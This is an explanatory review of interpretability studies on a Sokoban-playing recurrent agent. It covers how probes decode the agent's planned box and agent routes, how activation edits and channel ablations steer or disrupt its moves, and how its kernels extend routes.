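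The agent may build routes in parallel because its architecture makes it hard to do anything else. This is a simpler explanation than the team's suggestion that the agent learned to do so because it makes planning more efficient. The kernels are the same for every square, so one that lengthens a route will also lengthen any other route that looks the same locally. Working on one route at a time would take additional machinery. Standard search programs, by contrast, usually extend one candidate at a time. Parallel growth is therefore not surprising in a DRC, but it helps explain how the network can have routes for four boxes so early in an episode.

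Bush and colleagues present all these examples as qualitative evidence. The examples show that routes can grow in each of these ways, but not how often this happens on ordinary Boxoban levels, or whether routes grow from boxes more often than from targets.

### The corridor experiment

If a route grows by only a few squares per tick, the agent should need more time when the reason to avoid a push lies at the far end of a long route. Bush's team built a set of levels to test this.

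Each level has a corridor with a single entrance. The entrance square is a target with a box next to it, and the agent starts beside this box. A second box and target are at the far end of the corridor. Pushing the near box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward of 1 but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the second box or solve the level. To solve the level, the agent has to push the near box out of the way and go into the corridor.

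The team made versions of each design with corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, then rotated and reflected them. They tested the agent with zero to five thinking steps and reported how many steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels at each corridor length. The last column includes the three ticks the network always runs before a move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
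|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

The paper contains two inconsistencies, neither of which affects the trend. The sentence reporting these results gives the second corridor length as 4, but the set has no corridors of that length, so the result must be for length 6. The text and the caption of the results graph also both give 80 levels for each length, but the text describes only eight designs. Each design in the team's other handcrafted sets yields eight versions, so eight designs would make 64 levels here, and 80 levels would require ten designs.

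The agent needs one more thinking step, or three more ticks, for every four squares of corridor. That is about 1.3 squares per tick. The estimate is rough because the team could add time only in whole game steps and the 50% threshold is arbitrary. Still, it is well below the three squares per tick that the convolutions allow.

The difference matters for testing the heuristic explanation of thinking time, in which the extra steps only give information time to cross the board. On an 8x8 board, any two squares are at most seven squares apart, counting diagonal moves, and the convolutions pass information diagonally and through walls. Nine layers, or one game step, are therefore enough to carry a signal between any two squares. A corridor of length 14 has to bend to fit on the board, so its far end can be close to its entrance in a straight line. If the network only had to detect a box somewhere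 nearby, the longest corridors should not need three thinking steps. The delay grows with the length of the path, which suggests that the computation follows the corridor.

This still does not prove that the network is planning moves. A program could mark, one at a time, every floor square from which the far box is reachable, and avoid any push that splits the marked region. It would also take longer on longer corridors, but it would not represent a route for the agent.

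To see what happens during the delay, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps in each of five levels with corridors of length 14, and decoded its route at the end of each step. The agent solves all five levels with these thinking steps and none without them.

In the first of these levels, the agent starts below the near box, and the entrance target is above the box. At the third tick, the probe's label for the box's square is UP, meaning the agent is about to step up and push the box onto the target. This is the move that loses the level when the agent has no extra time. Over the following thinking steps, arrows spread backward along the corridor from the far box until they reach the entrance target, which the agent must step onto to get inside. The label for the near box's square then changes from UP to RIGHT, so the decoded plan now has the agent push the box aside.

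Bush and colleagues report the same sequence in the other four levels, with different directions. The examples come from all three layers, so the pattern is not specific to one layer. They describe the agent as realising that it must not block the corridor, but the maps show only that the route reaches the entrance and the first push changes. The maps are three ticks apart, so they show the timing only roughly.

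The spread of the arrows is hard to explain with a heuristic that only marks dangerous pushes, because it wouldn't have to store the direction of the agent's later steps through the corridor. The five levels are chosen examples, but the relation between corridor length and thinking time comes from the full set. Even that set contains only a few basic designs, and their rotations and reflections are not really independent tests.

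The success rates also depend on the design of the levels. The team later built 200 similar levels, with a tempting push at the entrance of a corridor and corridors of various lengths. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of them, although it had solved at least half of the shortest corridor levels in the first set. With enough thinking steps, it solved the vast majority. Extra thinking steps therefore helped in both sets, but the number needed for a given corridor length may differ between them.

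The 200 levels also allow a stricter test. If the agent avoids the tempting push because its planned route has reached the entrance, adding the missing arrow to its memory by hand should have the same effect as extra thinking time.

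## Does changing the decoded plan change what the agent does?

Researchers add an arrow to the decoded plan by changing the numbers in the network's memory so that the probe gives a square a new label. They then let the agent play on. If the agent relies on the information that the probe decodes, its moves should match the new label.

A probe can predict an agent's behaviour from information that plays no part in choosing its moves. For example, the network also has to estimate the reward still to come, which depends on how many steps the level will take. It might compute routes only for that estimate, while a separate, greedier computation picks the moves. If the routes and moves usually agreed, a probe would predict the agent's pushes well, but erasing the routes would not change its play. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore test whether editing the plan changes what the agent does, following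 Kenneth Li and colleagues, who argued that such an edit is needed to show that a network uses the information.

### Writing an arrow into the memory

To write label $k$ on a square, Bush and colleagues add the 1x1 probe's vector for that label, $w_k$, to the cell state $g$ at that square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The probe's score for any label $j$ then becomes

$$w_j^\top g' = w_j^\top g + w_j^\top w_k$$

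The score for $k$ rises by $\|w_k\|^2$. The other scores also change, by amounts that depend on how closely their vectors line up with $w_k$. The edit is the same size regardless of the memory's previous contents, so $k$ may not end up with the highest score.

The team tested this on two sets of handcrafted levels. Each level has a short route and a long one, and the agent takes the short one without intervention. In the *Agent-Shortcut* levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the *Box-Shortcut* levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either route.

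Each edit has two parts. The researchers add the vector for NEVER to the squares of the short route, using the agent label in Agent-Shortcut levels and the box label in Box-Shortcut levels. They also add the vector for a direction at the start of the long route, on the first square the agent would step onto in Agent-Shortcut levels and on the box's own square in Box-Shortcut levels. They keep adding NEVER at every game step until the episode ends, but stop adding the direction once the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

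Repeating the edit makes it stronger than the formula suggests. If the forget gate $f$ is 0.9 at each of the three ticks, 73% of an addition remains at the next game step. Repeated additions would then build up to about 3.7 times the original vector if nothing else in the network reacted.

### Steering the agent onto the longer route

The team designed 25 levels of each type and made eight rotated or reflected versions of each, for 200 levels per set. An edit succeeds only if the agent solves the whole level by the long route. As a control, the team repeated the edits with vectors from five randomly initialized probes, scaled to about the same length as those from the trained probes. The table gives the average success rate over five probes, with standard deviations in brackets.

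| Levels | Layer edited | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) |
| Agent-Shortcut | 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) |
| Agent-Shortcut | 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) |
| Box-Shortcut | 1 | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| Box-Shortcut | 2 | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| Box-Shortcut | 3 | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained vectors did much better than the random ones on average in every row, but the random results varied widely. Five success rates can average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 only if at least one is above two-thirds, so at least one random probe steered the agent onto the long path in most of the Agent-Shortcut levels. There are only two routes, so an edit that scrambles the memory along the short one may leave the long one as the agent's best option.

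In five of the six rows, the trained average is less than two standard deviations above the random one. The exception is box routes at layer 3, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones almost never did. This is the clearest evidence in the table that the content of the edit matters, not just its size. A trained vector for the wrong direction would be a stricter control than a random one, because it would be more similar to what the network normally stores.

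The small spreads for the trained probes are not very informative because the five probes probably have nearly the same weights. The team trained them all on the same data, and their F1 scores are almost identical. The 200 levels also come from only 25 designs.

### Stronger edits and more squares

Bush's team also multiplied the vectors by a strength $\alpha$ and wrote directions on zero to three squares of the long route. The table above gives the results for a strength of 1 and one square. Success fell when $\alpha$ was too low or too high. Writing on more squares helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. The team's explanation is that weak edits barely change the stored labels, while strong ones push the activations outside the range the network normally produces.

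Next, Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER part and wrote only the directions. This worked less well in both sets of levels, but the drop was much larger in the Agent-Shortcut levels. They infer that the network plans the agent's path and the boxes' routes by different mechanisms, and that avoiding squares marked NEVER matters more for the agent's path.

A simpler explanation is that the directional edit stops as soon as the agent takes its first step on the long path, and nothing then prevents the agent from turning round. Reversing a box is harder, because the agent has to reach the box's other side to push it back, and sometimes it can't. One push may therefore commit the agent to the long route when one step does not, so the same mechanism could be at work in both cases.

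### A new plan, or just a new move?

An edit could also succeed without changing any plan. The directional part concerns the first step or push of the long route, so it might simply force the agent's next move. The NEVER part might force each later move by steering the agent away from whichever square of the short route is next to it. The agent would then complete the long route because each move was forced.

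To check this, Bush and colleagues decoded the plan from layer 3 again after four steps, with and without the edit. In their examples, the arrows follow the short route without the edit and the long route with it.

The edit and the probe use the same vectors, so the decoded label on an edited square would tend to change even if the edit had no effect on the network's later computation. But the team did not edit the squares further along the long route, so the network must have produced the arrows decoded there itself. The edit therefore did more than force a single move.

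However, the agent may already be on the long route after four steps. It could have been forced onto that route and planned the rest afterwards. Maps decoded before the first move would show whether the plan changed before the behaviour did. The published maps are also selected examples, so they do not show how often the plan changes like this.

### Replacing thinking time

The 200 corridor levels from the end of the previous section, which Bush's team call *Cutoff* levels, are a better test. In these levels, the agent has to push a box away from the corridor entrance instead of onto the target there. Without thinking steps, it fails all 200.

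The team tried three edits. The *Agent-Only* edit writes an agent direction on the entrance target, as if the agent were going to step onto it and into the corridor. The same arrow appeared there during thinking steps in the earlier examples. The *Box-Only* edit writes a box direction on the near box's square, so that the box should move out of the way. The third edit does both. The team repeated each edit at every tick until the agent moved the box, and counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level.

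With the right edit, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed, as it does when it has more time to think. The results depended heavily on the layer:

- At layer 2, the Agent-Only edit was highly successful, while the Box-Only edit did no better than random vectors.
- At layer 3, the Box-Only edit did much better than the Agent-Only edit.

The Agent-Only result is the best evidence from Bush's team that the agent uses the decoded plan as a plan. The entrance target is on the far side of the near box, so the agent cannot step onto it in its next move. Writing that step into the agent's memory changed what the agent did with the box beforehand. An edit that affected only the next move would not have this effect.

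Any edit that made the agent hesitate before the greedy push might help it by accident, because the agent can solve most of these levels if it has enough time. The random vectors control for this remaining alternative, since they should cause hesitation too.

Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. At layer 2, the planned step into the corridor would conflict with the planned push onto the target, and the network would change the push. An edit at layer 3 would come too late for this check, but the network could still update the boxes' routes. However, the layers are not fully separate, because the top layer's hidden state feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. An edit at layer 3 should therefore reach layer 2 soon afterwards, unless the lower layers don't use that part of the signal.

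### Editing ordinary hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI object that Bush's team tested their edits only on simple handcrafted levels. In the Shortcut levels, the agent has two workable routes, and the edit only has to change which one it takes. The Cutoff levels are a harder test, because the agent's default push loses the level, but they are also built around a single choice. Success on these levels shows that the stored labels can affect behaviour, but not how much they affect it on an ordinary puzzle, where most alternatives to the agent's plan are bad. Taufeeque's team therefore edited their own agent's memory on the hard Boxoban levels.

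They also changed the formula. Let $h$ be the activations that the probe receives and $p$ the probe's vector for the desired label. The team looked for the smallest change to $h$ that raises the score $p \cdot h$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, which here is a target score and not a multiplier. The solution is

$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)}{\|p\|^2}$$

For example, take $p = (3, 4)$, $h = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 10$. The current score is 3, which is 7 short of the target, and $\|p\|^2$ is 25. The edit therefore adds $7/25 = 0.28$ times $p$, which gives $h' = (1.84, 1.12)$. The new score is $5.52 + 4.48 = 10$. If the score had already been above 10, the edit would have changed nothing. Adding $p$ itself, as Bush's team do, would give $(4, 4)$ and a score of 28.

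For direction labels, the team also set the scores of the other four labels to zero, so that the memory no longer strongly encoded the old direction. They report needing this more precise method to see any effects on the hard levels.

At each time step, the team edited only the current square of the relevant box, target or agent, and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The table shows the results from the revised version of their paper, using the target score that worked best for each probe.

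| Edited label | Target score $\alpha$ | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 30 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 10 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 40 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 30 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Only edits to the box directions strongly affect what the agent does, which suggests that edits don't work mainly by forcing the next move. In the FAR.AI probe, the agent label is the direction in which the agent leaves a square, so the label on its current square is its next move. If edits mainly forced the next move, editing the agent label should succeed most often, but it succeeded only 7.1% of the time. Edits to box directions have a stronger effect even though the agent usually has to walk to a different side of the box before pushing it.

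The team attribute many of the failures with box directions to deadlocks. The agent seems not to follow an edited arrow that would leave a box stuck, for example against a wall that the box has to get away from later. The best-case score is meant to allow for this by testing all three alternative directions for a box and counting a success if the agent follows any of them without causing a simple deadlock.

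This score would be higher than the average even if the three attempts differed only by chance. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed $1 - 0.507^3 = 87\%$ of the time, slightly more than the observed 82.5%. The same calculation gives 19.8% for agent directions, against an observed 20.7%, and comes within about a point of the observed rate for the other two labels. The rise from 49.3% to 82.5% therefore isn't evidence for the deadlock explanation, though that explanation may well be right. The average is the better summary. On hard levels, the agent follows an edited box arrow about half the time.

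### Why the two teams disagree about the agent's path

Edits to the agent's path worked better than edits to box routes in Bush's experiments, but hardly worked at all in the FAR.AI experiments. This gap is too large to ignore, although the numbers are not directly comparable. Bush's team edited many squares repeatedly and counted whole levels, while the FAR.AI team edited one square and checked for a specific change in behaviour. The probes also use different agent labels.

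The FAR.AI team's handcrafted levels suggest a reason. In one, the agent can reach a single box by two equally good paths, and edits to the agent directions reliably determined which path it took. In more open levels with many possible paths, the agent directions had less influence and the box directions guided the agent better. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent follows its box plan where it can and uses the agent directions as secondary guidance.

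This would explain both sets of results. In an Agent-Shortcut level, both paths lead to the same boxes, so the box plan is compatible with either and the agent directions can determine which one the agent takes. On a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent has to go. An edited step that leads elsewhere conflicts with the box plan, which the edit doesn't change.

### What happens when the editing stops

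The FAR.AI team found that the agent usually recovers when they impose a worse plan and then stop editing. In a nearly empty level, they imposed a roundabout route for the box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent worked out a shorter route and took it. Bush's main experiments could not have shown such a recovery, because the NEVER part of the edit continued until the end of each episode. The runs without the NEVER part could have, and some of the failures in those runs may have been recoveries.

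The level with two equally good paths was an exception. Without the edit, the agent took three steps to the right, went back to the start and then went left. When the team wrote one of the two paths into its memory on the first step only, the agent followed that path without turning back. Being slightly further along the path does not explain this, because the unedited agent turned back after three steps to the right. The edit must have had a lasting effect on the memory, so a written plan can persist without further edits, at least when the agent has no better alternative.

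Taufeeque and colleagues think the recoveries may occur because they edited only the current square, while the rest of the memory still held the old route, which conflicted with the new arrow. The network may also keep recomputing its arrows from the board, correcting an imposed mistake the same way it corrects its own during thinking steps. Both explanations could be true, and telling them apart requires knowing which numbers hold the route and how each square affects its neighbours. For the FAR.AI agent, Taufeeque and colleagues later traced the plan to individual channels, which researchers can edit without a probe.

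## Which parts of the network's memory store the plan?

A linear probe adds up many channels at once, so it can decode a future push without showing which channels hold it. The FAR.AI agent's hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. In *Interpreting learned search*, a differently titled version of their path-channel study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 by hand as the agent played. They found that many single channels mark one kind of future move, and they call these *path channels*. In one middle-layer channel, for example, a strongly negative number on a square means that a box there will later move down.

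### The 96 channels

| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will go in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will go in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, on the agent's own square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, on every square | 4 |
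| Entity | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the team could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The box channels divide into three for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The agent channels are also uneven, with three, two, one and four in the same order. Nothing in the game favours one direction, so these differences probably arose by chance during training, as did the positions of the channels in the list.

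The figure of 59 is approximate because some channels don't clearly fit their group. According to the team's notes on each channel, one of the "combined" channels marks only boxes going left, another mainly marks targets, and a third is unclear except for one square that seems to track time or the expected reward. The classification of the 20 box channels is more certain.

### Checking the labels

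Someone looking for patterns in 96 videos may see some that aren't there, so the team checked its labels by trying to reconstruct each channel from 17 simple maps. Five maps show the current positions of the agent, floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets, and empty targets. The other twelve describe future moves. For each direction, they mark where a box will move that way, where the agent will move that way, and whether the agent's next move is in that direction. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of these maps that best fits the channel's activations, and the correlation between the two measures how good the fit is.

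| Group | Correlation using all 17 maps | Using only the five maps of the current board |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66% | 21% |
| Agent movement and next action | 51% | 13% |
| Combined path | 48% | 23% |
| Entity | 77% | 71% |
| No label | 40% | 16% |

Adding the future moves improves the fit a lot for the path channels and hardly at all for the entity channels, as expected if the labels are right. The team also writes that the five current-board maps gave correlations below 20% for all channels. This conflicts with the team's own averages for three of the groups, most obviously the entity channels, but the comparison still supports the labels.

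A correlation of 66% means the maps account for only about 44% of the variation in a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the correlations as lower bounds, because each map is either on or off at a square while the activations grow gradually, and because the channels also mark routes that the agent later rejects. This is reasonable, but these mismatches make the regression a fairly rough check. Among the box channels alone, the correlation ranges from 36% to 86%.

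More surprisingly, the fit for the unlabelled channels also improves greatly with the future moves, and is then only eight points below that of the combined channels. Some of the plan may therefore be in channels that the team could not interpret.

### Why the channels are out of line with the board

The team repeated each regression with the maps shifted by up to two squares vertically and horizontally, and kept the shift that fitted best. Only 25 of the 96 channels fitted best without a shift. Nearly all the others store each square's information one square up, one square to the left, or both.

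This seems to conflict with the results from Bush's agent, where a probe that used only the numbers at one square decoded that square's labels very well. The difference probably comes from the encoders. Bush and colleagues used 3x3 kernels with one row of padding on every side, so each output square sits at the centre of its window. The FAR.AI encoder has two layers of 4x4 kernels, which have no central square. With the usual padding, a 4x4 window reaches one square up and left, and two squares down and right. After two layers, the window reaches two squares up and left, and four down and right, so its centre lies one square down and to the right of the output. Information about a square would then tend to end up above and to the left of it, which matches the direction of the observed shifts. Later kernels can move information again, which would explain why the channels don't all have the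 same offset. This explanation is an inference from the architecture, and neither team gives it.

It is harder to explain how probes without any shift worked on the FAR.AI agent itself. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reached an F1 of 86.4% for box directions using the activations at a single square. But only four of the 20 box channels have no offset, two for down and two for right, so the probe had no aligned box channel for up or left.

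Some of the shifts do little harm to a probe's accuracy because they run along the route. For example, if a channel for boxes going left stores everything one square too far to the left, a probe that ignores the shift goes wrong only at corners and at the ends of the route, because neighbouring squares on a straight leftward route have the same label. The probe could also correct some of these mistakes using the combined channels, several of which are aligned. It could therefore score well despite the shifts, but it may be reading a slightly blurred copy of the plan.

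### Short-term and long-term channels

Box channels are also more likely than agent channels to mark distant moves. Short-term channels mark moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels mark moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction, but only one of the ten agent channels is.

The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when two boxes cross the same square. Suppose one box will leave a square to the right at step 4 and another will leave it downwards at step 20. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so they can't hold both moves for long. A long-term channel can avoid this conflict by storing the second move until the first is over. The second move then passes into the short-term channels by a mechanism described in a later section.

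The team tested this on squares where a downward move came after a move in another direction. It averaged the activations of three short-term and three long-term channels for boxes going down. The long-term channels were active well before the first move, and the short-term ones became active only after it.

The memory therefore holds information about later pushes that the decoded plans in the earlier sections leave out. The Box Push Direction label records only the next push from a square, so the correct label before step 4 is RIGHT, and a probe trained on it learns to ignore the later push. However, the channels cover only two time ranges. If three boxes crossed one square, two of the later moves might both be in long-term channels, with no obvious sign of which comes first.

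The team used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well single channels predict moves. AUC is the probability that a channel activates more strongly on a randomly chosen square with the move than on a randomly chosen square without it. A channel that does no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The short-term channels score above 95% for box moves in the next 10 steps, and several score above 99% for the next action. The long-term channels approach or exceed 95% for later moves, so together the two kinds cover about 50 steps.

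These are high scores for single channels without any training, but a high AUC can still allow many false positives when the move is rare. If 5 of 100 squares have a downward push coming and the AUC is 95%, each of those five is outranked, on average, by almost five of the other 95. A map drawn from that channel could have nearly as many false marks as true ones. The border walls also make a high score easier to achieve, because the network can rule them out without a plan. The AUC results show that the channels carry the right information, but not that each one marks a route with few errors.

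Time ranges explain only part of the duplication, because 13 short-term box channels still represent just four directions. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that copies in several layers also help the plan spread faster. With a copy in each layer, a route can advance one square per layer in each tick.

### Removing the memory from some channels

Even if a path channel shows the plan, the network might store the plan elsewhere and recalculate the channel's contents from the board at every step. To test this, the team tried to remove only what the channels had accumulated from earlier steps, in an experiment it calls a single-step cache ablation.

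The intervention first runs the network on the previous observation from a blank memory, which gives the hidden state the network would have if the episode had just begun. It then copies this state into the chosen channels, leaves the others alone, and lets the network continue with the current observation. The chosen channels still contain everything the network can compute from one board in three ticks, such as the positions of the targets and the first few squares of a route, but they lose whatever took longer to work out.

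| Channels replaced | Number | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |

The team describes these as percentage drops compared with the original network, which solves 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps. If the drops are relative, as this wording suggests, the three solve rates are about 32%, 69% and 45%.

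The last row controls for the number of channels replaced. Replacing 59 channels would do more damage than replacing 37 even if all channels were alike, but with equal numbers, replacing path channels still does about four times as much damage. The long-running part of the computation is mostly in the path channels.

The ablation may also lower performance by creating conflicts between path channels. The replaced channels hold an initial version of the plan while the others hold the finished version, and the two may disagree. Entity channels would hardly change, because recomputing them from the current board gives nearly the same map of targets. The drop for path channels may therefore include the effect of these conflicts as well as the loss of stored information. This effect should be strongest when only some path channels are replaced, which makes the 41.3% harder to interpret than the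 57.6%.

A channel can also be important without storing anything for long. According to the team's notes, removing one of the entity channels changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. The network evidently needs the positions of things in the level, but it can recompute them at each step.

The 10.5% drop shows that the other 37 channels have some memory. In their list of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the unlabelled ones as "not very useful", but in the main text they write that these channels are sometimes important and seem to matter on harder levels. The second description fits the ablation and the regression better. The team suspects that these channels hold heuristics for choosing a route, and is confident that they affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels.

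### How little the cell state carries

In a standard LSTM, the cell state $c$ is the long-term memory, and the forget gate $f$ controls how much of it is kept at each step. The team used mean ablation to test whether this is true of the Sokoban network. Mean ablation replaces activations with their average over many episodes, which removes any information specific to the current level.

| Component replaced by its mean | Fall in solve rate |
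|---|---|
| Forget gate $f$ | 2.66% |
| Cell state $c$, at the first tick of every step | 21.28% |
| Any one of the gates $i$, $j$ and $o$, or the hidden state $h$ | 100% |

The network can therefore do without most of what the old cell state contributes. If $\mu$ is that average contribution, the update from the first section becomes approximately

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

The formula no longer includes the old cell state, but the old hidden state still enters through the convolutions that compute $i$, $j$ and $o$. The plan therefore passes from tick to tick mainly through the hidden state and the kernels that act on it. This matters for tracing the plan because the kernels are fixed weights that researchers can inspect, whereas a plan held in the cell state would stay where it was.

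A loss of 21% is still too large to call the cell state irrelevant. The total failures in the last row are less informative than they look, because the gates $i$, $j$ and $o$ also bring the current board into the memory. Losing one of them could break the network even if that gate carried nothing over from earlier steps. For the hidden state, the cache ablation is the better test because it leaves the network with a realistic memory.

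Bush and colleagues decoded their agent's plans from the cell state and steered the agent by editing that state. The decoding doesn't conflict with the FAR.AI result, because the cell state after the third tick is mostly new and is computed from a hidden state that already held the plan. The two states also look very similar in the FAR.AI network. The successful edits suggest that more information may flow through the cell state in Bush's agent than in the FAR.AI network, but only the same ablations on Bush's agent could settle this.

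### From the plan to the next move

To turn a map of box routes into moves, the network must also compute where the agent has to stand for each push, how it can get there, and which move to make now.

The first of these jobs requires only a shift. In the example from the second section, the agent stands on F and pushes a box down from C, the square below, onto the target D. The box-down channel marks C, but the agent has to move down from F, so one agent-down channel in the middle layer copies the box-down channel shifted up by one square. The kernel also has weights of the opposite sign at its two lower corners, which help select one of several parallel routes.

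Copying flips the sign, because this box-down channel marks its squares with negative numbers and the agent-down channel uses positive ones. The negative box-down activation makes the gates $i$ and $o$ negative, and it makes $j$ high because the kernel for $j$ has negative weights. If $i = -0.8$, $j = 0.9$ and $o = -0.8$, and we ignore the old cell state, the new cell state is $ij = -0.72$ and the hidden state is $-0.8 \times \tanh(-0.72)$, or about +0.49.

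The copied pushes leave gaps where the agent has to walk from one push to the next. The agent channels fill these gaps with their own extension kernels, which lengthen a path until it reaches the agent's square or a box. Bush's team guessed from the errors in its decoded maps that the network plans the boxes' routes first and then adds the agent's movements where needed. The weights of the FAR.AI network support this guess.

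The agent channels mark every future step at once, including steps on many squares where the agent isn't standing. Four *grid-next-action* channels in the top layer, one for each direction, pick out the next one. Some gates subtract the box channels from the agent channels, which cancels pushes that belong to later parts of the plan. At the first tick of each step, another channel marks the agent's position, and the forget gates of all four next-action channels also respond to the agent's square. Agent channels for one direction also reduce the activity of the next-action channels for the other three. By the second tick, the channel for the coming move is strongly active on the agent's square.

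The team found the forget gate to be important only here, where it lets the signal on the agent's square build up over the ticks. The gates can also multiply activations together to select the arrow at the agent's position, which a linear probe can't do.

In the last stage, max-pooling takes the highest value anywhere in a next-action channel and spreads it over the whole board in one of four *pooled-next-action* channels. This discards the location, but the output layer needs only the direction. The pooled channels are ready at the third tick, and the output layer turns them into the move, so a change to a route during that tick probably comes too late to affect the move on that step.

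### Editing the channels

If the labels are right, writing a different direction into the channels should make the agent go that way. The team collected 10,000 transitions from Boxoban levels and changed the activations according to the labels, either multiplying them by a constant or adding a constant to them. An edit succeeded if it made the agent take an alternative target action. The table compares the results with those of the 2024 probes.

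| What the team edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The first two rows confirm the last part of the route to the output, but they are not evidence of planning, since even a reactive network must represent its next move somewhere. The box channels are more interesting because editing them usually works even though they lie several stages before the output. Adding the agent channels raises the success rate by less than two percentage points.

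The agent channels do worse alone because they matter only when the agent isn't about to push a box, and the team did not exclude cases when it was. This agrees with the earlier finding that the FAR.AI agent follows its box plan where it can and uses the agent directions otherwise.

### Do probes find the wrong thing?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that edits based on their channel labels are more effective than edits based on the probes. A stronger claim would be that the channels are the representation that causes the moves, while the probes find one that only predicts them.

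This could happen because training rewards a probe for good predictions, whether or not the network uses the channels it reads. Suppose two channels carry the same information but the network uses only the first to choose its moves. The probe may well give both channels equal weight, and half of any edit along its vector would then go to a channel that doesn't affect the moves. Someone who had identified the first channel could put the whole edit there.

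For boxes, though, the results give little support to the stronger claim, because the difference is 3.8 points and the two uncertainty ranges overlap. A probe that steers the agent almost as well as the hand-labelled channels must rely mostly on activations that the network uses.

For the agent's moves, the difference is 32.5 points, far too large to be due to chance. The agent probe seems to miss much of what controls the agent's steps. Its sparse version needed 121 non-zero weights, almost twice as many as the box probe, so an edit along its vector is spread over more channels. The next-action channels could add to the problem, because they predict the agent's next step extremely well but do not predict the rest of its path.

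Other differences between the experiments could explain part of either gap. Taufeeque and colleagues ran the 2024 probe tests on hard levels, and the table gives the probes' best-case scores. These are probably the right scores to compare with the channel figures, because the channel test also accepts any alternative action, but the team reports no rule against deadlocks for that test. If the channel figures were instead averages over single attempts, they should be compared with the probes' averages of 49.3% and 7.1%, and the channels' advantage would be much larger.

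The offsets may also matter. The probe edits changed the activations at the square itself, but most path channels store that square's information at a neighboring position, so the probe edits would partly miss it. Repeating them with the offsets corrected, on the same transitions as the channel edits, would show whether the probe had found the wrong representation or the edits were just applied at the wrong positions.

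## How do the weights extend a route from a box and back from a target?

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the FAR.AI agent's fixed weights to learn how the network builds the routes stored in its path channels. They found kernels that mark the first few squares of a route near boxes and targets, kernels that extend these marks square by square, and negative contributions that stop the extension at obstacles.

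The maps that Bush and colleagues decoded did not show whether routes really spread from square to square. A weight that connects a path channel on one square to the same channel on the next gives a route a direct way to spread.

### The first squares of a route

The encoder has two convolutional layers with no nonlinear function between or after them, so each number it outputs is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. Each gate in the memory layers then takes a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so researchers can replace the two encoder layers and the gate's sum with one kernel that acts directly on the image.

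A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose the first layer computes $a_s = x_s + 2x_{s+1}$ from the pixels $x$, and the second computes $b_s = 3a_s + a_{s+1}$. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$b_s = 3x_s + 7x_{s+1} + 2x_{s+2}$$

Two kernels of width 2 have become one kernel of width 3. For gate $c$ in layer $d$, the combined kernel is

$$W^{d}_{ce} = W^{d}_{ci} * W_{E_2} * W_{E_1}$$

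where $*$ is convolution, $W_{E_1}$ and $W_{E_2}$ are the encoder's two 4x4 kernels, and $W^{d}_{ci}$ is the gate's own 3x3 kernel. Two 4x4 kernels combine into a 7x7 kernel, and adding the 3x3 kernel makes it 9x9. The result is exact except near the edge of the board, where padding interferes.

Each combined kernel has 81 positions and three colour components, so it can be drawn as a small picture. In the agent's input image, targets are red, boxes brown and the agent green, while the blue component is high only on empty squares. A red patch on the left of a kernel's positive half means a target to the left of a square raises the gate on that square. The encoder's 32 output channels have no obvious meaning individually, so none of this could be read from them.

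These pictures show the $o$ gates of four box channels in the bottom layer, one per direction. A box or the agent raises the gate on squares that lie in the channel's direction, and a target raises it on squares that lie the opposite way. A box-right channel would therefore be expected to have a raised gate to the right of a box, where the box may be going, and to the left of a target, where a box may be coming from. The box-right channel pictured is an exception, because its kernel starts routes only at the box and the agent. Backward routes for rightward pushes therefore have to start in one of the other five box-right channels.

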